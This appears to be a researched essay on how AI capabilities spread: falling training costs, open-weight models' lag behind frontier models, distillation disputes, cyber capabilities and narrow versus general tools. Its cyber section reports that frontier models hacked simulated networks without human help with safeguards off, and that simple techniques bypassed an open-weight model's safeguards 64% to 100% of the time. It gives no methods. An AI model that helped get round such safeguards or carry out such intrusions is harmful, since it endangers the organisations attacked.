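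The same change could make automation affordable for much smaller firms. The bakery could afford to spend about $65,000 over five years on its inspection system, including maintenance. That is too little for an engineering team to build the system, but it might be enough for a programmer directing a few agents.

Agents still have trouble working across a company's existing software. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* gives them requests in small simulated companies, which use 47 imitation business apps in total, and grades the resulting records. The best model completed only 43% of the human resources tasks. Zapier sells automation software, and its benchmark tests whether agents can use existing connections between apps, which may be harder or easier than building new ones. For now, an employer that let an agent edit its personnel records would have to check every change.

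## How capabilities spread beyond the first developers

At first, only one or two companies can offer a new capability, and they decide who may use it. As training gets cheaper, other developers reach the same level. Once one of them publishes its model's weights, nobody needs permission to use the capability.

### The access and performance effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this process with a simple model:

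performance = algorithms(hardware(spending))

The hardware function converts dollars into operations, and the algorithm function converts operations into performance. As both improve, a developer needs less money to reach a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A developer that keeps spending the same amount also gets a better model, which they call the performance effect. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) had already described both effects for training data instead of computation.

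Suppose a model with a new capability would cost $250 million to train today, and this cost falls 3.9-fold a year, as in the earlier training example. A large developer spends $100 million on each training run, a medium one $5 million and a small one $50,000. The table shows what each developer's best model would cost to train with today's prices and methods.

| Date | Large developer | Medium developer | Small developer |
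|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $100 million | $5 million | $50,000 |
| After 1 year | $390 million | $20 million | $195,000 |
| After 3 years | $5.9 billion | $297 million | $3 million |
| After 6.5 years | $695 billion | $35 billion | $347 million |

The large developer passes $250 million after about eight months, the medium one after almost three years and the small one after a little more than six years. As with a buyer waiting for a price to fall, the time a smaller developer takes to catch up depends only on how fast costs fall and on a ratio, in this case the ratio between the two developers' budgets.

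The medium developer is therefore always 2.2 years behind and the small one 5.6 years. By the time the medium developer gets the capability, the large one can train a model that would have cost 20 times as much. More developers gain access to the capability, but the large developer stays ahead. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes a similar pattern in the market, where open models make existing tasks very cheap while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

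A developer's lead is worth less when performance on a task has a ceiling. Software for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so the leaders had little left to gain while everyone else caught up. In financial trading, a model slightly better than a rival's can be worth a great deal.

Pilz and colleagues first assume that each developer's spending stays constant, that all developers have the same methods, and that each can use only the models it trains itself. They then relax all three assumptions. Leaders' spending has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If the large developer in the example increased its budget by a factor of 3.5 each year, the medium one would take about five years to match what the large one first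 achieved in year three. Secrecy also favours the leaders. OpenAI published the details of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023.

### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Open-weight developers have caught up much faster than the example suggests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days before each major open-weight model's release a publicly available proprietary model had first scored at least as high on an Artificial Analysis index. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, and 175 days for Amazon Ergo, which came out on December 1, 2026.

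The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. No open-weight model had overtaken it by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Raschka says companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer.

Epoch AI reported in May that the lag on its general capability index had averaged four months since January 2026. Its October 2025 estimate was three months.

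These results fit the prediction that large developers reach new capabilities first, although the developer that uses the most computation doesn't always lead. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, with about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out a month later and scored slightly higher, despite using about an eighth as much computation in training.

How quickly followers catch up is harder to explain with the access effect alone. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, came within two index points of GPT-5 with about an eleventh of its training computation. If the computation needed falls threefold a year, an 11-fold reduction should take more than two years, but Moonshot needed less than six months. Epoch AI labels its estimate of GPT-5's training computation as speculative, and the margins of error on the two scores overlap. Still, Moonshot probably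 either had other ways to catch up or built a model that is weaker than its score suggests.

### How the lag depends on the benchmark

The same open-weight model can be three months behind the frontier on one test and seven months behind on another. The table shows this for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) released in June 2026. The general index result comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?*. The cybersecurity results come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models.

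| Test | Earlier closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| 70 short cybersecurity tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Simulated attack on a company network | Claude Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |

The network attack has 32 steps, so a model has to keep a plan going for a long time. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence than the results on short tasks, because AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

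Developers can also tune their models for well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks. It finds open models 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions outsiders can't see. A buyer whose work doesn't resemble any public test should probably expect the longer lag.

Whether the gap appears to be growing or shrinking also depends on the tests. In the 17-benchmark comparison, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. But on the Artificial Analysis index, it was almost 10 months in December 2024, near its widest, and had narrowed to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026.

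A lag in months also doesn't show how much more the leading models can do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, based on METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lead lets them handle tasks about 1.74 times as long.

### How soon a home computer can run it

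In an August 2025 Epoch AI study, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, Somala and Emberson found that a single Nvidia RTX 5090 could run models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The RTX 5090 is a gaming graphics card that cost less than $2,500. The study considered models with up to 40 billion parameters, which take up at most 20 GB of the card's 32 GB of memory at four bits per parameter.

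According to the study, developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer. The study is also more than a year old. The largest open-weight models don't fit on such a card. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which at four bits each would fill 550 GB, or the memory of 18 cards. A home user can therefore download the best open-weight model on the day it comes out, but has to rent hardware to run it or wait for a smaller model to match it.

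### Other routes from one developer to another

Pilz and colleagues' third and least realistic assumption is that developers can use only the models they train themselves. A capability can reach other people by several routes, each with its own cost and gatekeeper.

| Route | Main cost to the recipient | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model independently | research, chips and a training run | governments that restrict chip sales |
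| Copying published or leaked methods | staff and a training run | developers that keep methods secret |
| Distilling a rival's model | tokens from the rival, and training the student | the rival, by closing accounts or hiding the model's reasoning |
| Buying access | the price per token | the provider, at any time |
| Downloading published weights | chips to run the model | the developer, but only before publication |
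| Stealing weights | a break-in or a corrupt employee | the developer's security staff |

Copying methods has become harder. Leading developers now publish so little that, according to Pilz and colleagues, methods spread mainly when employees change jobs.

Distillation is cheap compared with the research it replaces. Suppose a company collects a million 10,000-token answers from a rival's model. At $50 per million output tokens, GPT-6 Astra's list price, those 10 billion tokens cost $500,000. The company still has to pretrain a model good enough to learn from the answers, so distillation replaces only part of the work. The rival may struggle to stop the collection, since the requests can look like any heavy user's and the company can spread them over many accounts.

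In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation isn't itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing ones. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. The technique is common, but the American complaint is that companies distilled a rival's models in violation of its terms.

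The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, closing the accounts used for distillation would lengthen the lag considerably. If the other two are right, closing them would slow Chinese developers somewhat, but they could still catch up through their own research. Kimi K2.5's low training computation is consistent with both views, because distillation and better methods would each reduce it.

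### When price no longer limits a dangerous capability

Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to spread the same way useful ones do. Large developers usually encounter them first, and then more and more people can obtain them. Cyberattack skills are the best-documented case.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on AISI's hardest simulated company network, which has strong security controls and no planted way in. Both models broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 a run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest of 12 runs cost about $50. It also notes that the network had no security team and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real attack on a well-defended company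 would probably be harder and cost more.

Even if it cost ten times as much, $1,680 would not deter a criminal who hopes for a large ransom. By comparison, AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the earlier, easier network used to test GLM-5.2. That would cost $2,400 at $120 an hour, the rate Ord used for a software engineer.

Open-weight models can be even cheaper. On that earlier network, AISI found that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

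At these prices, the main barrier to using the capability is getting a provider's permission. AISI ran its December tests with the models' cyber safeguards off, so the public versions may not give customers the same help. OpenAI has said it can't rule out that Astra meets its "Critical" threshold. A model can meet that threshold, for example, by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. A provider can refuse such requests, watch for misuse, close accounts or offer the full capability only to approved users.

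Open-weight developers lose most of these controls when they publish a model's weights. Users can run a copy where nobody monitors it, and AISI notes that they can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed the safeguards of GLM-5.3, Zhipu's next model, 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu.

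Attackers already use both open and closed models. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes a November report in which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre found a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but they were not new types of attack.

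A developer can also try to leave the capability out of the model. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled its failure rate, but the score was still far above its predecessor's 33%. Much of the skill probably comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot wants to keep. Someone with the weights could also train the model further on the missing material.

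Governments have so far concentrated on closed models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk doesn't appear to cover open-source models. US policymakers also debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 but decided against it, according to Mozilla.

### Using the lead to prepare defences

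If large developers find dangerous capabilities first, others have some time to prepare before those capabilities spread. Pilz and colleagues argue that developers should spend this time sharing what they know with governments and using their stronger models for defence. For example, a leading model could find a software flaw before weaker models can exploit it.

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders. Anthropic describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without human help. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. They conclude that similarly strong abilities became available to everyone else about five months later, with GLM-5.3.

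One objection is that a few months isn't long enough. In AISI's tests, open-weight models trailed by 6 to 10 months on cybersecurity for most of 2025 but only 4 to 7 months by mid-2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar lag for GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's cyber index. Developers can gain some time by using a model for defence before announcing it.

Defenders may also be slow to use the time they get. Finding a flaw helps only after the software's maker has fixed it and users have installed the fix, and publishing a fix can reveal the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. In this case, shortening the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it would help more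 than giving defenders more warning.

Papadatos, a critic of open release, told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, supports open release. His company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach, and he argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos considers that argument overstated.

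Tucker and colleagues anticipated this disagreement in 2020, arguing that the net effect of wider access depends partly on how fast defenders adopt protective measures and on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same improvement. The National Cyber Security Centre reported that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it saw, which suggests that adoption is the larger problem for now. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that, after the December tests, the centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If open-weight models remain six to seven months behind, one could match its result by about June 2027.

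## Whether narrow tools spread before general systems

GPT-6.2 Astra and GLM-5.3 are general models, so their hacking skills came with many other abilities. An older expectation is that AI will spread mostly as narrow tools, each good at one job, and that these will reach people long before general systems do.

For most of the history of AI, narrow tools spread first because no general system competed with them, as with spam filters and chess programs. The claim that narrow tools spread before general systems can be tested only when developers can supply the same capability in both forms. In that case, it means that most users get the narrow form first.

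A system can be narrow in its training, its deployment or its use. Its training is narrow if the developer taught it one task or a few related tasks. Its deployment is narrow if its operator restricts it to one job. Its use is narrow if people want only one thing from it.

| System | Training | Deployment | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane forecasting model | narrow | narrow | narrow |
| General model that answers an airline's customers | general | narrow | narrow |
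| Chatbot that one person uses only to translate letters | general | general | narrow |
| Chatbot that a family uses for homework, recipes and taxes | general | general | general |

In this section, a narrow tool is one that a developer built or tuned for a particular job. This excludes the airline's assistant, because the supplier can offer the same model to a law firm, and a customer who gets around the airline's instructions may be able to use it for something else. If such assistants counted, narrow tools would seem to be everywhere. Tuned language models are a borderline case, because they start from general pretraining.

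### The case for narrow tools

A model for one job can usually be much smaller than a model for every job, which makes it cheaper to run. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak and colleagues (2025) apply this to AI agents. They call a language model small if it runs on an ordinary consumer device quickly enough for one user, which in 2025 meant most models under 10 billion parameters. They estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much to serve as one with 70 to 175 billion.

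Belcak and colleagues argue that small models suit agents because most of an agent's requests are repetitive and limited, such as extracting a date from an email or filling in a template. Other software often reads the answer, which then has to be in exactly the right format. A general model can produce many formats and occasionally uses the wrong one, while a developer can tune a small model to produce only one. The researchers work for Nvidia, which sells chips for both data centres and home computers, and some of the small models they cite as evidence are Nvidia's own.

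Specialisation can also improve quality. It has often been easier to build a program that plays one video game well than one that plays dozens. Workers in large economies specialise too, but partly because each of them has to learn a trade from scratch and can do only one job at a time. AI models aren't limited in the same way, because a developer trains a model once and can then run thousands of copies.

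Narrow tools are easier to test than general systems. Anyone can compare a hurricane model's forecast with the storm's actual path within days. Nobody can test a general model on everything its users might ask. A small model can also run on a clinic's own computer, so patient records stay in the building and the model works without an internet connection.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) predicts more broadly that a collection of AI services could do everything a general agent could. He reasons that people value AI for services such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that no single service needs every ability. Developers could test the services separately and reuse the reliable ones, and one of the services would be developing new services.

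Drexler mainly argues against the idea that powerful AI has to be a single agent that modifies itself and pursues its own goals. He says a system can focus on one task while knowing a lot about the world, and that such knowledge can improve translation, so his view doesn't require narrow training. A general language model restricted to translation would fit this view well, so the rise of general models doesn't refute it.

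### The case for general systems

A developer can spread the cost of a general model over every job it does, but has to recover the cost of a narrow tool from one job. Sharing one model across many jobs also lowers the running cost, because requests can be processed together in batches.

On the $3-an-hour chip from the earlier serving example, a 7-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter produces about 470 tokens a second for a single user, which costs $1.77 per million tokens. The 40-billion-parameter model in that example cost $0.22 per million tokens with a full batch. A firm that rents a chip to run its own small model for one user at a time would therefore pay about eight times as much per token as it would to share a much larger model.

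The small model catches up at about eight simultaneous users, and a firm that already owns a suitable computer pays no rent. Belcak and colleagues accept that central hosting may sometimes cancel out small models' advantage. They expect better scheduling software and falling set-up costs to help small models, but consider the question open.

General training also helps when data for a task is scarce. Suppose a hospital wants software to read the handwriting of one retired doctor and has only 300 transcribed pages. A model trained on those pages alone would probably do badly. A model first trained on millions of pages by other people could use the 300 to adjust to this doctor's handwriting. The final product might still be narrow, but the developer would need general training to make it.

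General models also have advantages when people's needs change. Building a narrow tool for a new kind of report takes longer than describing the report to a general model, and a company may not need the report often enough to justify the work. With narrow tools, employees also have to find the right one and learn what input it takes.

When a task uses many narrow tools, someone has to move results between them. Suppose an insurance claim passes through ten tools that take a minute each, and a clerk spends a minute on each of the nine handovers. The claim takes 19 minutes. Even if every tool became instantaneous, the handovers would still take nine minutes, so faster tools could little more than double the speed of the process. A general agent could handle the handovers instead of the clerk.

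Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, uses the same reasoning, known as Amdahl's law, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. If a human supervisor causes half the delay in a trading program's decisions, speeding up the program can at most double the overall speed. Gwern concludes that users will prefer AI that acts on its own to AI that only advises. This is mainly an argument for autonomy, since a trading program can act without supervision and still do nothing but trade. It supports generality only where the steps to be joined are very different from one another.

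Gwern adds that an agent can always choose to take no action, so it should do at least as well as a tool that only gives answers. Similarly, a general agent with access to a hurricane model can forecast as well as the model, although running the agent adds to the cost. General systems may therefore increase the use of narrow tools instead of replacing them.

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson*, based on 70 years of AI research, that methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Speech recognition and computer vision followed a similar course. Sutton's argument is about how developers should build a system, and a narrow product can follow it, as the 1997 program did even though it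 could only play chess. The argument applies mostly against narrow tools whose advantage comes from hand-written expertise, because that advantage tends to disappear as computation gets cheaper.

### How many tasks justify a narrow tool

A narrow tool that does a job as well as a general model is worth building when:

number of tasks × saving per task > development cost

Suppose a narrow tool costs $50,000 to build and 0.1 cents per task to run, while a general model costs 1 cent per task. The tool saves 0.9 cents per task, so it pays for itself after about 5.6 million tasks.

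| Change | General model, per task | Narrow tool, per task | Development cost | Tasks to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 cent | 0.1 cents | $50,000 | 5.6 million |
| Both running costs fall tenfold | 0.1 cents | 0.01 cents | $50,000 | 56 million |
| Development cost also falls tenfold | 0.1 cents | 0.01 cents | $5,000 | 5.6 million |
| Only the general model gets cheaper | 0.1 cents | 0.1 cents | $50,000 | never |

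Cheaper general models therefore weaken the case for narrow tools unless the tools also become cheaper to build. A tool that looks worthwhile when a firm decides to build it can still lose money. Suppose a firm spends $50,000 to build a tool that it expects to use for 3 million tasks a year over three years. At today's prices, the tool would save $81,000 in running costs. If the price of the general model falls fivefold a year while the tool's running cost stays the same, the tool saves $27,000 in the first year and $3,000 in the second. In the third year, the general model is cheaper to run than the tool, so the tool saves nothing more and the firm has lost $20,000 overall.

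Real prices in autumn 2026 were already close to the last row of the table. A request with 2,500 input tokens and 500 output tokens cost 1 cent on GPT-6 Sol and 0.05 cents on GPT-6 Luna. If Luna can do the job, the general option costs half as much per task as the narrow tool in the example. Even a narrow tool that cost nothing to run would need 100 million tasks to earn back $50,000.

Accuracy can matter more than running cost. If the narrow tool makes one fewer mistake per 100 tasks, and each mistake costs $1, it saves another cent per task. The break-even point then falls to 2.6 million tasks. If both running costs fell tenfold, it would rise only to 4.6 million, because the saving from avoided mistakes would stay the same. A narrow tool is therefore a safer investment when it is more accurate than when it is only cheaper to run.

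Most of the development cost is people's time. Belcak and colleagues estimate that tuning takes a few chip-hours, but a developer also needs roughly 10,000 to 100,000 examples. If someone earning $30 an hour spends a minute on each, the examples cost between $5,000 and $50,000. A firm that already uses a general model for the job can instead collect examples from its logs, after removing private information. Drexler's idea of a service that develops other services would lower the development cost further. If AI could build the tool for $500, the original break-even point would fall from 5.6 million tasks to about 56,000.

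### Hurricane forecasts and protein structures

Hurricane forecasting is one of the clearest successes for narrow AI. Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones predicts the path, strength and wind structure of tropical storms up to 15 days ahead. Its three-day forecasts are on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026). The US National Hurricane Center began using DeepMind's model in its official forecasts in 2025, as Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*. When Hurricane Isaias formed in October 2026, DeepMind's model correctly predicted from the start that it would head for the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models at first predicted a path towards southeastern Louisiana.

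*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, in the season up to September 6, the model's errors in predicting a storm's path five days ahead were up to 30% smaller than those of the center's official forecasts. The two were about equally accurate on storm strength, and a method that combines several models did better than either. The center's forecasters also accept slightly larger errors to keep their forecasts from changing suddenly every few hours, because an evacuation order is hard to reverse.

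The method behind the model is cheap by the standards of language models. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) trained four copies of their model, each with about 180 million parameters, using 490 chip-days per copy. At an illustrative $3 per chip-hour, training all four would cost about $141,000. A 15-day forecast takes just under a minute on one chip, or about 5 cents at the same rate, so the 1,000 scenarios that DeepMind now produces for each storm would cost about $50.

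A language model would be badly suited to producing the same output directly. Each forecast step in the 2025 version gives 84 values at about a million points around the globe, so a 15-day forecast, which has 60 steps, contains more than 5 billion numbers. Even at one token per number, writing them out at GPT-6 Luna's price would cost about $2,600, and there is no evidence that the forecast would be accurate. A general agent can run the weather model instead, because DeepMind has published the weights.

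Within weather forecasting, however, DeepMind succeeded by making its model broader. Forecasters previously needed coarse global models to predict a storm's path and detailed local ones to predict its strength. WeatherNext Cyclones predicts both. DeepMind trained it on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 storms. This fits the argument about scarce data, since 5,000 storms are few to learn from and the global data adds information about how the surrounding atmosphere behaves.

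More specialised models are still useful for short-range forecasts. *Tianmu-TC* (2026) describes a cyclone-only model that takes about two days to train on one graphics card. The model estimated storm strength more accurately than GenCast, an earlier DeepMind weather model, and predicted storm paths about as well. However, GenCast is easier to beat than WeatherNext Cyclones, because its developers trained it on general weather data and the researchers had to infer storm strength from its global forecasts.

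*TC-Next* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made a more direct comparison. Its model forecasts storms 6 to 24 hours ahead from satellite images and the weather fields that WeatherNext Cyclones predicts. In the 2025 western Pacific season, it had smaller average errors in storm strength than DeepMind's storm tracker, and similar or smaller errors in position. Some of the gain came from the satellite images, so specialisation doesn't explain all of it. The test also covers only one season in one ocean basin.

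The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has also added a small, narrow correction to the output of its broad AI model. Lowry reports that the model predicted storms' paths well in 2025 but their strength less accurately than a simple forecast based on past averages. The correction, introduced in August 2026, cut the error in storm strength to a third when developers tested it on the 2025 season. It doesn't yet cover the sets of many forecasts that professionals prefer.

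AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is another specialised system that spread early. DeepMind released the code in 2021, more than a year before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. General language models have since caught up in popularity, but biologists mostly use them for work other than predicting protein structures.

### Historical ciphers

With historical ciphers, general models spread first. Researchers were already developing specialised AI to break them when people with access to the newest general models began solving them by the dozen, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026). Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October 2026 that AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September.

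One solver, Carter Church, an engineer at a cybersecurity firm, used GPT-6 Astra to read a coded letter from 1809 to one of Napoleon's generals. The model took six hours, and Church needed to learn very little about code-breaking or the period. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) adds that he gave it a single blurry scan from a 1969 journal. The model had to transcribe the symbols as well as break the code, tasks usually done by different specialists. A narrow code-breaking program would have needed a person or another program to do the transcription.

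By the volume formula, a general model is also the better choice here. If a specialised system cost $50,000 and people used it on 50 ciphers, it would have to save $1,000 on each to recover its cost. Few historians would pay that. Church said many such ciphers go unread because historians have more important problems to solve. Checking a solution takes relatively little work, since a correct one turns meaningless symbols into readable text. Church reviewed the result over several evenings and then asked Tomokiyo to verify it.

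The same formula gives a different answer for large archives. The Straits Times describes an AI system that a French team trained to transcribe 14,600 pages of Latin from the medieval archives of Notre Dame. The work would take decades by hand. A development cost of $50,000 would add about $3.40 per page. The same cost would add half a cent per page for another project, which aims to transcribe 10 million pages of Hebrew manuscripts.

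The Notre Dame system recognises 88% to 94% of characters correctly, so a page of 2,000 characters contains 120 to 240 errors. That is probably good enough for finding a name in the archive, but a historian quoting a passage would still have to check it. A general model might now do better, and at this volume a new $50,000 system could pay for itself on savings alone only if the general model cost several dollars a page to run.

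### Sending easy work to small models

A company can route requests, sending easy ones to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends using small models for agents by default and reserving large models for cases such as complex reasoning, safety-critical judgement and combining information from very long texts.

Belcak and colleagues examined three open-source agents and estimated how many of their requests a tuned small model could handle. The last two columns show how much each agent would save if all its requests used the same number of tokens:

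| Agent | Purpose | Requests a small model could handle | Saving if the small model costs a tenth | Saving if it costs a thirtieth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | imitates a software company | 60% | 54% | 58% |
| Open Operator | automates office workflows | 40% | 36% | 39% |
| Cradle | operates programs through the screen | 70% | 63% | 68% |

Making the small model three times cheaper adds only a few percentage points to the savings, because the requests left to the large model account for most of the remaining cost. The real savings would probably be smaller. Easy requests tend to be short, so 60% of the requests may account for much less than 60% of the tokens. The shares are also Belcak and colleagues' judgements about what small models could do. They didn't replace the large models in these agents and measure the results.

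It can be hard to know in advance which requests are easy. One solution is to try the small model first, check its answer and pass failures to the large one. This saves money when:

small model's success rate > (small model's cost + checking cost) ÷ large model's cost

If the small model costs 0.1 cents, the large one costs 1 cent and checking is free, trying the small model first saves money when it succeeds more than 10% of the time. If each check costs half a cent, it has to succeed more than 60% of the time. This kind of routing therefore works best for tasks with automatic checks, though a bad answer that passes the check can cost more than the routing saves.

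Switching models partway through a task also loses the benefit of caching. Suppose an agent has built up a history of 100,000 tokens on GPT-6 Sol. If stored input gets the 90% discount that OpenAI offered on GPT-5.6, rereading the history costs 2 cents. GPT-6 Luna's list price is 20 times lower, but it would have to process the history from scratch for 1 cent, so switching only halves the cost of that input. An agent can avoid this extra processing by giving the small model a short, separate task that doesn't need the full history.

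The evidence is better that small models can match larger ones on particular skills. Belcak and colleagues cite an 8-billion-parameter model from Salesforce that beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 that outperformed versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 on reasoning. These comparisons don't adjust for cost. At equal cost, the small models could do even better, because a buyer could run ten or more attempts for the price of one from a larger model and keep the best, if a test could identify it.

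But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 are now old, so beating them isn't enough to show that a company should tune a small model in late 2026. The company also has to compare the tuned model with cheap general models such as GPT-6 Luna, which need no tuning, and include the cost of developing the tuned model and keeping it up to date.

### What spread first

Narrow tools for forecasting storms and predicting protein structures spread before general systems did, and they still make the core predictions. Both tasks have large collections of scientific data and outputs that researchers can check against measurements, and neither is naturally a language task. Specialists in both fields also wanted better answers enough to use a separate tool.

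For ciphers and much of office work, general models spread before narrow tools, because they can already read the input and many of the tasks are too rare or too varied to justify a separate system. Specialised translation programs were in wide use long before chatbots, but people now use general models to translate too, so an early lead for narrow tools doesn't have to last.

Cheap general models seem to be spreading faster than tuned narrow ones, at least in business. Frontier models lost share of usage on Ramp in 2026, probably mostly to cheaper general models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the only two companies in Ramp's index. This indirect evidence doesn't show how many customers had tuned a model for one job, and it leaves out open-weight models that firms run themselves. The companies also rarely publish their models' sizes, so a low price is only a rough sign that a model is small.

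If Belcak and colleagues are right about agents, many narrow tools may still spread, but after general systems. Their method starts with a company that already uses a large general model. The company records requests to the model and its answers, groups them into recurring tasks and tunes a small model for each task. These records let the company identify which tasks are common enough to be worth the effort, and they provide the examples for tuning. But by the time the company has enough examples, a newer general model may do the same tasks for less.

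## Profit as the motive for AI development

Many people explain the whole AI industry by the profit motive. They say developers build the capabilities they expect to pay best, buyers adopt the ones that save or earn them more than they cost, and engineers work hardest on cutting the cost of whatever sells in large volumes. On this view, AI for programming improved early because programmers are expensive and their employers will pay a lot to save their time.

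People who say that profit drives AI can mean three things. On the current-profit account, developers want to earn money from products they sell now or will sell within a few years. On the labour-replacement account, they accept heavy losses today for a chance to take over a large share of the work that employers now pay people to do. On the market-selection account, developers need not intend to make a profit. Firms that ignore returns lose their funding or shrink relative to their rivals, so the firms that remain look as if they had aimed for profit, whatever mission their founders announced.

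In 1950, the economist Armen Alchian illustrated selection with travellers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random. If only one road has petrol stations, everyone still driving later will be on that road, even though they chose it by luck.

| | Current profit | Labour-replacement bet | Market selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | rises and falls with expected sales | runs far ahead of sales for years | follows whatever customers and investors will fund |
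| Products | tools for customers who already pay | agents that can do whole jobs | rivals end up selling similar products |
| Prices | cover full costs once a product is established | may stay below full cost to win users | fall towards the cheapest rival's |
| Narrow or general | narrow wherever the volume justifies it | general, because jobs mix many tasks | whichever earns more |

### What the leading developers earn and spend

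OpenAI and Anthropic are useful test cases because AI is nearly all they sell. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost 50% more than in the second, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Its adjusted operating loss still rose, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. OpenAI was spending about $2.09 for every dollar it took in, down from $2.51 a quarter earlier. The adjusted figures leave out some costs, such as share-based pay. With share-based pay included, OpenAI's second-quarter loss was $12.3 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*.

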